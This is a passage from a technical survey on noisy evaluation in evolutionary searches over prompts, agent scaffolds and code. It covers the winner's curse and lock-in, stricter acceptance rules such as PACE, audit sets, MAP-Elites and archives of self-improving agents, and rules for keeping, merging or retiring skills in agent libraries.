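The formula applies to the best candidate of a generation whether or not the search accepts it. The bias is larger among accepted candidates, because a bad candidate needs luck to be accepted. Suppose a single candidate is 6 points worse than the incumbent and the noise in the comparison is also 6 points. The candidate has a 16% chance of scoring higher than the incumbent. When it does, its measured gain is 3 points on average, although accepting it lowers the true score by 6.

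To check the formula, Hu and Tang ran searches in which Qwen language models rewrote the instruction they followed on a task, and also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. They used some of those items as a mock selection set, picked each generation's winner on it, and used the remaining items to measure how much of the winner's lead was real. With 16 items in the mock set, the real share was between 1% and 51%, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and several set sizes, *h*² differed from the observed share by 0.06 on average. It was too high where a few rewrites did catastrophic damage, because such extremes are rare in a normal distribution.

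The formula also did well on average in ordinary searches with small selection sets. For changes accepted in the first generation, Hu and Tang combined it with the effect of acceptance and took the true spread from separate pilot runs. With 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. But on one task it predicted 7.0 points when the observed value was 12.9, and on another it predicted 5.9 when the observed value was 1.9. The formula is a good guide to how serious the problem is, but it can't reliably correct a single result.

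### How a search can get worse while its scores rise

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In *regressional Goodhart*, noise alone causes this, because selecting for a noisy score also selects for lucky errors.

Suppose every candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, and the search accepts the best of four whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. If the noise is 6 points and the incumbent's own score is accurate, at least one candidate has an 84% chance of looking like an improvement. With fresh items in each generation, the program would lose about 1.7 points per generation, even though every accepted change would show a measured gain. With noise of 1.5 points, the chance falls to 32% and the loss to about 0.6 points per generation. More items from the same evaluator reduce this kind of error, but they don't remove exploits,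 which can score well on every item.

Harmful candidates are common in practice. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often improved it. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the incumbent, and the average rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse. Using a stronger model to write the candidates changed these figures little.

### The pre-registered study

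In their main experiment, Hu and Tang measured how this affects complete runs. They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. The experiment had four settings. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). A 7-billion-parameter model also worked on TREC.

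Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 generations of four candidates. The search used *greedy acceptance*, which takes the best candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. It reused the same 16, 64 or 256 selection items throughout. The examples of mistakes that the model saw came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave it no extra information about the task. Each setting had eight runs per set size, and 600 held-out items measured the real gain. The averages, in points, were:

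| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed (*p* = 0.058). On that task, the runs with 16 items made no real gain, even though the selection-set scores in the search's log rose by 12.5 points.

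The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was within the noise, and on Banking77 there was little room for improvement. An earlier exploratory experiment had suggested that greedy searches made the model clearly worse on Banking77, as regressional Goodhart would predict, but that loss did not replicate.

Newer models have the same problem. Hu and Tang gave Qwen3.5-4B a competent instruction to start from and ran eight searches per task. With 16 items, the average apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

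### What reused items do to the incumbent

The formula assumes fresh items in each generation, but most searches reuse the same ones, so the incumbent's luck carries over to the next comparison. Suppose an incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 70% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 65% and average luck scores 65%, so the search rejects a real improvement of 5 points. Hu and Tang call this effect, which can occur when items are reused, *lock-in*. It is weaker when the candidate shares more of the incumbent's luck, as a light rewrite does because it will get many of the same items right.

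Lock-in also makes harmful candidates harder to accept. With 16 items, changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won on those items overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 that Hu and Tang's model gives for fresh items. These errors still accumulated, and scores overstated the incumbent's total gain by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten.

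It is less clear how many real improvements the search misses because of lock-in. In the last ten generations of the runs with full held-out scores, 14% of candidates appeared better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, and the search accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so these candidates may not have been improvements.

Drawing new selection items for every generation would prevent lock-in, but when Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the items stayed the same. The search accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and a larger share of them were harmful. Three runs are weak evidence, but the result makes sense if most candidates are harmful and each new set of items gives them another chance to be accepted by luck.

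### Larger selection sets or more candidates

A larger selection set is the simplest remedy and the only one in the study that improved complete runs, though only on TREC. Testing a candidate on 256 items takes 16 times as many evaluations as testing it on 16, so a search with a fixed budget can test fewer candidates.

Hu and Tang tested how the size of a reused validation set affects GEPA, which evolves instructions and returns the one that scores best on that set. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 programs with a 16-item set and 9 with a 256-item set. The real gains on TREC were similar, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256, but the gains measured on the validation set were 45.0 and 17.0. The small set did not harm the search here, apparently because the extra candidates made up for the worse choices between them, but it made the validation score useless as a measure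 of progress.

The result was different for MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that writes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them. Because the pool is fixed, a small validation set couldn't give it more candidates. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Another remedy is to require more evidence before replacing the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with greedy acceptance in the pre-registered study.

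*McNemar's test* uses only the items on which exactly one of the two programs is right. If the candidate is no better, it should win about half of these. The candidate passes if a result that good would occur by luck at most 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses are enough, since the chance of that is 1 in 32.

*Select-then-confirm* splits the selection set in half. It picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half, which was not used to pick it.

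The *Bayesian threshold* uses earlier experience of how good candidates usually are. Let μ be the average true gain of a candidate, which is often negative. If the incumbent's own score has no error, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

μ + *h*² × (measured gain − μ)

This estimate is positive only when the measured gain is above −μ*e*²/*s*². Suppose candidates are on average 2 points worse than the incumbent, with a true spread of 2 points. The threshold is then 18 points when the noise is 6 points, and about 1.1 points when the noise is 1.5. A search with a small test should therefore reject almost everything. Hu and Tang's version also allowed for the incumbent's error, and took μ and *s* from pilot runs on the same task.

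These were the average real gains with 16 selection items, in points:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the three rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so it avoided harm on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The Bayesian threshold finished 2.1 points below, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and *s* came from a single pilot run.

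The Bayesian threshold had worked well on single decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed saved candidates and drew fresh items for each choice, the average greedy decision with 16 items made the program 0.47 points worse, and the Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs, though Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. An incumbent with an inflated score is already hard to beat, so a stricter rule has fewer bad changes left to block and can still block good ones. A rule that rejects the large improvements often available in the first generation also does worse for the rest of the run.

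### PACE: acceptance as a betting game

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same items, one item at a time, and skip every item that both get right or both get wrong.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is right.
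3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds even if you check the result after every item and stop when it looks good, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

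The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 80 useless candidates could still accept up to four of them on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover a search that picks the best of several candidates and then tests only that one on the same items.

ZayxShawn tried PACE on prompts for small Qwen2.5 models, testing one new prompt per round on the same 40 items, and used 120 separate items to check whether each accepted change had helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and the search could make a large gain by removing it. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement. PACE made only the one useful change. With the smaller model, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance and reached the same final accuracy. With the larger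 model, PACE finished 20 points higher on average, but a few bad greedy runs caused the difference, and ZayxShawn does not treat it as a reliable gain.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and stayed at the starting accuracy. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did almost as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring statistical evidence before accepting a change, rather than from the choice of test.

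This safety means giving up some small gains. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and greedy acceptance captured all 18. Very small selection sets are a bigger problem, because the wealth can't reach 20 without at least eight more wins than losses. Hu and Tang point out that 16 items rarely produce such a lead. They tested PACE only on single decisions, where it avoided greedy acceptance's losses mostly by accepting nothing. In exploratory whole runs on TREC with 16 items, a related betting test accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8.

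The two papers agree more than they first appear to. ZayxShawn mainly counts bad changes, which PACE clearly prevents, while Hu and Tang mainly measure the final program, which seldom improved when bad changes were prevented. A strict test is still worth having when every change creates work or risk, for example when people must review each new version of a library program or other programs depend on its behaviour.

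### SIREN: reporting a score after the search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects the final reported score without changing the search. Once the search is over, SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and tests them on items the search never used. It randomly splits these items into two halves, uses one half to set each candidate's weight, and scores the weighted mixture on the other. It averages the result over ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

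The researchers tested SIREN on exam questions in mathematics and law with 11 open-weight models. The best score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference uses the same weighting. The weights are also nearly equal. With the settings in the main experiments, two candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. SIREN therefore reports a score close to the shortlist's average. This is lower than the best candidate's score, partly because that candidate may really be better.

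A second method in the same experiments comes closer to measuring what most users want to know. It picks a single winner on one half of the items, scores it on the other half and averages over ten splits. The reported best scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this average. Since the shortlists were fixed and the items fresh, this gap estimates the winner's curse from one final choice. It doesn't include the inflation that builds up when a search reuses its items for many generations.

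### The 64-item audit

Hu and Tang's most practical recommendation is an *audit set*, a small group of items that the search never uses. Once the search is nearly over, you score the starting program and the current one on these items and report the difference. With 64 items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 needed for a 20-generation run that scores four candidates per generation on 16 selection items each.

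Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the search's estimate of its own gain was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error of a single estimate from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so an error of about 6 can still make a useless run look successful. If two programs get different results on a fifth of the items, the error is about √(0.2/*n*) for *n* audit items, which is 5.6 points with 64 items and 2.6 with 300. Detecting gains of a few points therefore requires a few hundred audit items.

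Another correction uses only the search's own records. It estimates *h*² from the results on individual items and shrinks each winner's lead accordingly. This brought the average bias close to zero but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It shrank the leads too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks. It also can't correct the error that all candidates share, which keeps growing as items are reused.

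An audit set works only while it has no influence on the search. If an engineer audits five runs and deploys the one with the best audit result, the audit items become a selection set and that result is biased too. The engineer would then need another set of items to measure the deployed program.

### From instructions to code

Hu and Tang evolved instructions for language models, not code. The formula needs only each candidate's result on each item, so it applies to programs in principle, but the numbers may be quite different for code. A small edit to a scheduler might change its results on only a few of the 100 recorded days, which would make comparisons between versions less noisy. But a search that tests thousands of programs has a much larger κ than one that tests four. Exact scores, such as a count of the 512 points in a cap set, have no winner's curse however many programs the search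 tried.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* examines a case where programs' scores are far from exact. The programs were *agent scaffolds*, which answer a question through a series of calls to a language model. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students that has 30 questions a year. Each search scored its scaffolds on three rounds of the 2024 questions, or 90 answers, and the researchers then tested the chosen scaffold on the 2025 questions. They compared ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another system that evolves scaffolds, with asking a model for 50 scaffolds and keeping the best. They judged all three methods against hand-written code that asked the model the same question 5 or 10 times and took the most common answer.

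The chosen scaffolds looked good on the 2024 questions, but on the 2025 questions the accuracy of all three methods fell by more than 10 points, to below that of the majority vote. The later questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5 points. The researchers then ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on each question. Accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and the 50 independent scaffolds disappeared. One run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating one run of the scaffold chosen from those 50.

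A rough calculation shows that luck could explain much of this. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take about 60 rounds of the questions. With three rounds, it would be about 2.2 points. For 50 scaffolds, κ is about 2.25, so even if all were equally good, the best would appear about 5 points better than the average. Adding the 5 points that the majority vote lost gives a drop of about 10.

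Using 60 rounds for every scaffold would take 20 times as much computation as using three. The researchers instead recommend the evaluation cascade, which gives a longer test only to the scaffolds that do best on a short one. The second test can eliminate scaffolds that did well on the first by luck. Its scores are still subject to the winner's curse, because the search again picks the best of several, so the chosen scaffold needs one more fresh evaluation. For final results, the researchers advise using at least 300 test answers and reporting a 95% confidence interval.

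They also replace average accuracy with the *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every rival. Suppose one scaffold always gets 20% of the answers right, while another gets 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The second scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins nine times out of ten. Dominance suits a user who will run the scaffold once and wants the better result most of the time. The average is still the better measure for someone who wants the most correct answers over many runs.

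The scaffold selected from independently written candidates using the cascade and the new measure beat every scaffold selected without them. It did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. This makes a strong case for better evaluation, but evolving the scaffold still had no clear advantage over majority voting, which takes a few lines of code.

The advice on sample size also doesn't account for reusing questions. Under it, ten rounds of the same 30 questions count as 300 answers, but a scaffold that happens to suit those questions will keep its advantage in every round. Comparing scaffolds on the same questions removes some of this error, but removing the rest requires new questions.

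## Deciding which programs to keep, merge or retire

A corrected score measures how good a program is, but whether to keep it also depends on the rest of the collection. A mediocre scheduler may be the only one that can handle memory-heavy jobs, and an excellent one may be redundant.

Keeping a program also has more drawbacks in a library than in a population. Every library entry needs maintenance and makes it slightly harder to find the right program, whereas a weak program in a population does little harm until the search chooses it as a parent.

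### Grounds for keeping a program

| Ground | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Lower bound on its pass rate | A reliable program may do something nobody needs |
| Use | Number of recent calls | A year-end program sits idle for eleven months |
| Contribution | The library's score with it, minus the score without it | Two duplicates both look worthless |
| Difference | How far its behaviour is from the most similar program's | Some programs are unusual because they are wrong |
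| Ancestry | Scores of its descendants | The search has to pay for the descendants first |

How often a program is used is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is a poor guide to the program's value. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, points to a benchmark on which agents used their skills often but gained little from them.

Contribution is closest to what a library's owner wants to know. If *V*(*L*) is the score of library *L* on a set of tasks, the contribution of program *s* is

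*V*(*L*) − *V*(*L* without *s*)

Suppose a library solves 80 of 100 tasks, and either of two forecasting programs is enough to solve 20 of those 80. Removing one program leaves the score at 80, so each has a contribution of zero, but removing both lowers the score to 60. A system therefore has to recalculate contributions after every removal. With 200 programs and 100 tasks, measuring every program's contribution once takes about 20,000 task runs, and most of the differences in score will be smaller than the noise. Working systems mostly rely on signals that take less compute.

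### Niches for different programs

MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve's program database borrows from, makes programs compete only with others of the same kind. The user chooses a few features, such as code length and time per decision, and divides their possible values into *niches*. Each niche holds one program, its *elite*. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an elite and write a new program from it.
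2. Run the new program and measure both its fitness and its features.
3. Find the niche that matches those features.
4. If the niche is empty or its elite has a lower fitness, put the new program there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the best scheduler so far keeps 85% of the cluster busy, but its code is long and slow. A new scheduler that is also long and slow and reaches 84% is discarded. Another that reaches 79% with short, fast code is kept if the elite in its niche reaches only 76%. Ranking by fitness alone would have placed the 84% program above the 79% one.

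The niches can be cells in a grid, but six features with ten divisions each would give a million cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) describes an alternative that spreads a fixed number of centres over the feature space and assigns each program to the nearest one. It also notes that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, which matters when each one is a long simulation.

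The result is a map of what is possible at each combination of features. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced the algorithm, notes that the map can supply a replacement when a behaviour stops working. If a change to the cluster made slow decisions unacceptable, its engineers would already have the best fast scheduler found so far.

The map protects only the kinds of variety that the user thought to measure. If it sorts schedulers by length, for example, it may keep two that make identical decisions and discard one that works on a different principle. The winner's curse and lock-in also affect every niche, though retesting the elites on fresh items would remove some that won by luck.

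### Keeping programs for their descendants

Most searches keep some weak programs for the ideas in them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps almost all of its programs, which are coding agents made of Python code around a fixed language model. The agents edit their own code, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

The search starts with one agent in its archive. In each round, it selects a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. A simplified version of the rule could weight each agent by its score divided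 by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children would get a weight of 0.05, while a childless agent that solves 30% would get 0.30.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues report that the archive did better than a version that always modified the latest agent. This is good evidence against following a single lineage, but it doesn't show that an archive has to keep every agent, because they did not compare it with one that kept only, say, the best ten. With 80 rounds, the archive could hold at most 81 agents. Deciding what to keep is harder in a search that writes a million programs, and FunSearch's island resets are one way of clearing space.

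*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, keeps both the archive and the selection rule. Each agent's weight still depends on its own score, which may not predict well how good its descendants will be. For example, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks could have descendants that average 30%, while an agent that solves 35% could have descendants that average 45%.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia published in 2025, would favour Q. It scores an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools each clade's test results into a Beta distribution and chooses which agent to modify next by *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random value from each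 distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw.

Suppose one clade has passed 12 of 20 tests and another has passed 1 of 2. With a uniform prior, their estimated success rates are 0.59 and 0.50. The second clade still has a 37% chance of getting the higher draw, because two tests leave its success rate very uncertain. As results come in, the draws vary less and the search concentrates on the better clades.

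Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade values would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. A real search has only estimates of these values, and the estimate for a new agent is based on few or no descendants.

Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, use a program's prospects as a parent for another purpose, training the language model that writes the candidates. Their *search-value credit* rewards the model for each program by

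reward = *v* × *a* × *w*

where *v* is 1 if the program is valid, *a* is 1 if the search keeps it, and *w* estimates how likely the search's selection rules are to use it as a parent. Most parents come from the ten fittest programs. But when the search combines two programs, half the time it picks the second one from everything it has kept, favouring ideas unlike the first one's. An unusual program outside the top ten can therefore still earn a reward.

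This kind of credit is available before a program has any descendants, but it measures only the program's chance of having them. In seven runs on each of four routing and packing problems, search-value credit had the best average result of six methods on three of the problems. However, the 95% interval for the difference between search-value credit and a control that gives extra weight to exceptional scores included zero on all four. These results are weak evidence that opportunity to reproduce is a better training signal than fitness.

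Their search also avoids duplicates with a rule that takes very little compute. It keeps any valid program whose fitness differs by at least 0.0000001 from that of every program already kept. This blocks a copy with renamed variables. It would also block a different scheduler that passed the same number of tests, so the rule suits finely graded scores better than pass counts.

### Admitting changes to a library

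Most research on retirement is about libraries of skills for agents, where "skill" can mean different things. Li distinguishes six senses, including executable functions, written lessons and folders that combine instructions with scripts. Evidence about written lessons may not carry over to code, because an agent can ignore bad advice but a program that calls a faulty function gets the wrong result.

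Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, manage a library of at most 30 skills, all of them text. Each skill has a *utility*, based on how well the agent does on tasks that use it, and a *confidence*, which counts votes for and against it. The library changes as follows:

1. For each training task, the agent receives three skills, chosen for their relevance and utility.
2. The utility *u* of each skill used becomes 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*, where *r* is the average reward on the tasks that used it.
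3. A language model studies the most surprising results, grouped by type of task. It proposes new skills, edits, deletions and votes.
4. The agent attempts a selection set with the changed library. The changes stay only if the score of the whole library rises.
5. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, skills with a utility below 0.05 or a confidence of zero or less go to a "graveyard". No new skill may use a name from it.

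Step 4 matters most. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5% with the full system and 42.5% without that check. It scored 44.3% with no skills, so an unchecked library was slightly worse than none. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, but a 14-point gap is large.

The check may be less strict in practice than described. In one run with a smaller model, the library grew from five skills to ten in the first pass while accuracy on the selection set stayed at 17.5%. A check that requires improvement should have blocked these additions, unless it counted partial credit that the accuracy figure leaves out. The check also reuses its selection set, so some accepted improvements will be due to luck.

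*AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its library holds short rules, longer procedures and instructions for separate helper agents, all derived from an agent's past failures and successes. These are mostly text, although the longer ones are folders that can include code. Each addition comes with cases it should fix and cases it should leave alone. It enters the library only if it improves overall results on the cases it should fix and makes none of the others worse. Later revisions must pass the same cases.

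SELM would accept an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks eight, because the total rises. AutoRefine would reject it if any of the eight were among its protected cases. Removing AutoRefine's check lowered performance by 16.11 percentage points. The strict rule suits programs that other programs depend on, but it works badly when results are noisy. If each of 20 protected cases has a 5% chance of getting worse by luck, the rule rejects a harmless update 64% of the time. Averaging several runs of each case reduces these false rejections.

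Skills written as code can be tested for errors before anyone measures whether they help. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) represents each skill as two functions, one that decides when to step in and one that changes the agent's next action. Each skill must first run without errors on sample situations. It then gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and needs at least 0.60 if it addresses a known kind of failure or 0.75 if it opens a new category. MAP-Elites is more lenient with new categories, accepting any candidate into an empty niche. Both rules make sense, because a search needs variety, whereas a weak category in a library gives the agent one more wrong option on every later task.

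### Removing and merging skills

SELM's graveyard also helped, since accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50.4% without it. It is less clear whether the utility threshold helped. A skill that starts with a utility of 0.5 falls below 0.05 only after five updates in a row with no reward, and one that steadily earns a reward of 0.1 never does. In the run that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, the language model's votes caused all three retirements.

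Utility is also a doubtful measure of a skill's value, because it records how well the agent did on tasks that used the skill without comparing this with how it does without the skill. A skill that doubles the success rate on hard tasks can therefore have a lower utility than a useless skill for easy tasks. A fairer test would also run some of the same tasks without the skill.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separately tested three ways of managing skills. The agent made 50 or 100 attempts at a single problem, either a machine-learning competition or a program for a graphics chip. Its skills were also text, consisting of lessons it could write down after each attempt. The library started empty for every problem. One version deleted any skill that the agent had not selected for five attempts in a row. Another merged a new skill into an existing one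 when their similarity in meaning reached 0.8 out of 1. A third turned proven skills into standing rules that appeared in every prompt.

| Rule | Average gain over an unmanaged library |
|---|---|
| Delete after five unused attempts | 4.1% |
| Promote to a standing rule | 3.0% |
| Merge near-duplicates | 2.2% |

These are averages over three models and two benchmarks. All three rules helped in all six combinations, though sometimes by only about 1%. The unmanaged library was 2.1% better than having no skills. Tam and colleagues think merging works less well because a merged lesson can lose the details of when it applies, while a standing rule can remain after the solution it was meant for is gone.

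In one combination, deletion left 31 skills at the end, compared with 312 in the unmanaged library. This is largely a result of the five-attempt limit, because that model selected between six and seven skills per attempt and so could use only about 30 to 35 different ones in five attempts. The strongest model selected about one skill every two attempts, so under the same rule its library could hold only two or three skills in active use, plus any it had just written. The number of skills the limit preserves therefore depends on how often a model selects them, and five attempts would be far too short for a library that serves many kinds of task.

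Merging code needs more care than merging advice. Two functions can look almost identical but behave differently because of one symbol, so similar text is only a reason to consider a merge. A safer method is to run the merged function on the tests of both originals and of every program that calls either one. If it fails any test that an original passed, both originals should stay.

### Repairing dependencies

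*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) maintains a library in which skills depend on each other. The skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The system treats each one as an executable contract that specifies what the skill needs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. A graph records which skills use the output of others, whether the formats match and which skills duplicate or could replace each other.

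SkillOps measures each skill's health in five ways: how often it succeeds in use, how many duplicates it has, how well its inputs and outputs match its neighbours', how often it fails and whether it has a check on its output. It averages these over the library and starts maintenance when the change in overall health passes a threshold. Maintenance consists of merging duplicates, repairing skills with missing files, retiring skills and adding missing checks. Where formats don't match, SkillOps adds an *adapter*, such as one that converts a forecast in gigabytes to the megabytes a scheduler expects. It does nearly all of this with fixed rules, so a pass over 2,000 skills takes under a second.

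The library average can hide a serious fault. In a library of 200 skills, one that breaks completely lowers the average by at most half a percentage point, even if everybody needs it.

On 185 simulated household tasks, SkillOps succeeded on 79.5% with all its components enabled and 71.9% without library maintenance, a difference of 14 tasks. With only retirement disabled, it succeeded on 73.2%. These figures are hard to interpret. SkillOps retires a skill only if it has low utility and a duplicate exists, but the listed contents of the library at the tested size include no duplicates or damaged skills, so it is unclear what retirement could have removed. A task also counted as a success only if the plan exactly matched a reference sequence, so a different plan that also worked would have counted as a failure.

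A more direct test compared the success rates of seven other agents using the library before and after maintenance. Their rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points, which is probably closer to what maintenance alone can do for a library in good condition. Larger and more heavily damaged libraries might benefit more.

Song and colleagues also estimate how faults spread. If *R*(*s*) is the risk of skill *s*, they update it by

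*R*(*s*) ← (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it depends on

With α at 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that relies on one with a risk of 0.9 gets a new risk of 0.5. Switching off this adjustment lowered success by only 0.5 points, and according to the paper, it does not improve task success in the current system. The idea is still useful for retirement, because a program can fail when another sends it bad data. Its record should leave out such failures, or the library will retire the wrong program.

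### A retirement rule based on evidence

None of these systems accounts for how much evidence there is against a skill. The Beta posterior used earlier for reliability gives a rule that does: retire a program when the probability that its reliability is below 0.8 exceeds 0.9. With a uniform prior, the rule gives these decisions:

| Record | Probability that reliability is below 0.8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
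| No tests | 0.800 | Keep |
| 1 of 2 | 0.896 | Keep |
| 3 of 6 | 0.967 | Retire |
| 14 of 20 | 0.891 | Keep |
| 140 of 200 | Over 0.999 | Retire |

A program that passed 1 of 2 trials has the same pass rate as one that passed 3 of 6, but only the longer record is strong enough to justify retirement. The same is true of 14 of 20 and 140 of 200.

The rule retires programs too readily after the first test. A program that fails its first test has a probability of 0.96 and is retired immediately, while one that passes the first and fails the second is kept. If the library applies the rule after every test, a good program with a reliability of 0.9 has about a one in six chance of being retired at some point, mostly because of that first test. Waiting for ten results cuts this to about 3%. A program with a reliability of 0.5 still has an 83% chance of being retired at the tenth test.

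An informed prior is another remedy, but it can make the rule too lenient. With the Beta(19, 1) prior used earlier, the rule retires a new program only after it fails eight times in a row.

The right values for the two thresholds depend on how harmful each mistake would be. A probability of 0.9 is right if retiring a good program is nine times as harmful as keeping a bad one. If retirement is easy to undo, this threshold can be lower. The required reliability of 0.8 may be fine for a program that suggests ideas to a person, but it is far too low for a helper function that a dozen other programs call.

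### Rare programs and reversible retirement

Retirement rules based on use are most dangerous for programs that are rarely needed but essential. Suppose one program runs 200 times a month and saves a minute each time, and another runs once every two years and prevents a week-long outage. The first saves 200 minutes a month and the second saves an average of 420, but the deletion rule in the autoresearch study would remove the second almost immediately.

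A better rule would count only the times when a program could have helped. A recovery program is a candidate for retirement if nobody used it during three disk failures, but not if there were no disk failures. SELM partly avoids the problem because a skill's utility doesn't change while it is idle, and SkillOps avoids it by requiring a duplicate. Rarely needed programs also need deliberate tests, because otherwise nobody will find out whether they still work until there is an emergency.

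Before retiring a program, maintainers have to find everything that calls it, directly or indirectly. They can switch those callers to a replacement and run the callers' tests, or keep the old version for existing callers and hide it from new ones. SkillOps deletes a retired skill's links along with the skill, so maintainers have to redirect callers first, because the graph would no longer show afterwards that something is missing.

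Most retirements should be reversible. Storage is rarely a constraint, since 10,000 programs of 10 kilobytes each take up only 100 megabytes. Maintainers can move a retired program's code from the active library to an archive, along with its tests, its record and the reason it was retired. If the tasks change or the evaluator was wrong, they can test the program again and bring it back. They can require stronger evidence to bring back a program than to keep one, so that borderline programs don't go in and out repeatedly.

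Programs with known security flaws are an exception. Their records should remain, but nothing should be able to run these programs or use them as parents.

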